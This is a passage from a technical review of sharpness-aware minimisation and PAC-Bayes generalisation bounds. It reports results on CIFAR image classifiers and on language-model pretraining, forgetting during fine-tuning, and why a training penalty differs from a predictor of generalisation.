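The average errors are almost identical: 9.6% for both methods on CIFAR-10, and 32.1% for SGD against 31.9% for the bound on CIFAR-100. The tuned runs had an advantage because their settings were chosen on the test set. Training with the bound therefore needs less tuning but does not clearly improve accuracy. It was also less sensitive to batch size. Raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased ResNet18's error on CIFAR-100 by about 2.5 percentage points with SGD but slightly reduced it with the bound.

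The earlier comparison with held-out tests also applies to networks trained on the bound. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* lists 11 such networks whose priors were learned from part of the data. For ten of them, an ordinary test bound on the prior's centre was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) avoids splitting the data by learning the prior's centre with a differentially private version of gradient descent.

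### Language models

SAM remains popular and has many variants (*Incorruptible Neural Networks*, 2026), but its success on images has not carried over directly to language models. Singh and colleagues trained models with 24 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that SAM did slightly worse than AdamW, the standard optimiser, and needed twice the compute per step. With 23.9 million weights, the loss on held-out text was 3.71 for SAM and 3.69 for AdamW.

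They trace the problem to the size of the model's outputs, which also distorted the earlier Hessian scores. The curvature of the loss with respect to the output for one token is p(1 − p), where p is the token's predicted probability. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, even if the confident prediction is wrong. SAM can therefore lower the curvature by making the model overconfident. This effect dominated in language models, but in image models, changes in how the outputs respond to the weights roughly balanced it.

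Their modified method keeps only the second effect and adjusts the uphill step to match AdamW. It lowered the loss to 3.63 in the example, and from 2.63 to 2.61 at 1.2 billion weights. Better optimisers for language models typically give improvements of this size, but the modified method still needs twice as much computation per step.

Flatness may be more useful when someone will change the weights after training. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with SAM and then fine-tuned them. A small weight change raises the loss on the original data by about half the change's squared length times the curvature in that direction, so a flatter model should forget less. SAM gave a similar or worse loss after pretraining. But when a 60-million-weight model was fine-tuned on computer code, its loss on the original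 data rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW, at the same fine-tuning loss.

They also used SAM to train an existing one-billion-weight model on another 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the 4 trillion it had already been trained on. Compared with AdamW, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The goal here is tolerance to changes in the weights, so the result does not depend on a link between flatness and test error.

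### A penalty is not a predictor

Cheng and colleagues distinguish whether penalising a quantity during training improves the network in a particular setting from whether, across many trained networks, a lower value goes with better generalisation. They expect a quantity that predicts generalisation well to be a promising penalty in general, but a penalty can work without being a good predictor.

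Weight decay, which penalises weight length, often reduces test error, yet weight length is open to the rescaling problem. In one set of ranking tests, weight length worked well alongside large-noise sharpness for ResNet18 networks trained with the same optimiser, but poorly across four pooled architectures.

A sharpness penalty acts within one training run, where the architecture, the data and the initial scale of the weights are fixed, but a sharpness score used to predict generalisation must work across networks whose weights differ in size for reasons unrelated to generalisation. SAM's accuracy gains are therefore weak evidence that sharpness scores rank networks correctly, and the poor rankings in earlier sections do not show that SAM is useless.

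A measure that predicts generalisation well may stop doing so once training targets it, because the optimiser can lower the measure without improving the network. Singh and colleagues compared four training methods at 23.9 million weights. SAM reached the lowest maximum curvature, 2.7 compared with 10.6 for AdamW, but had the highest loss on held-out text.
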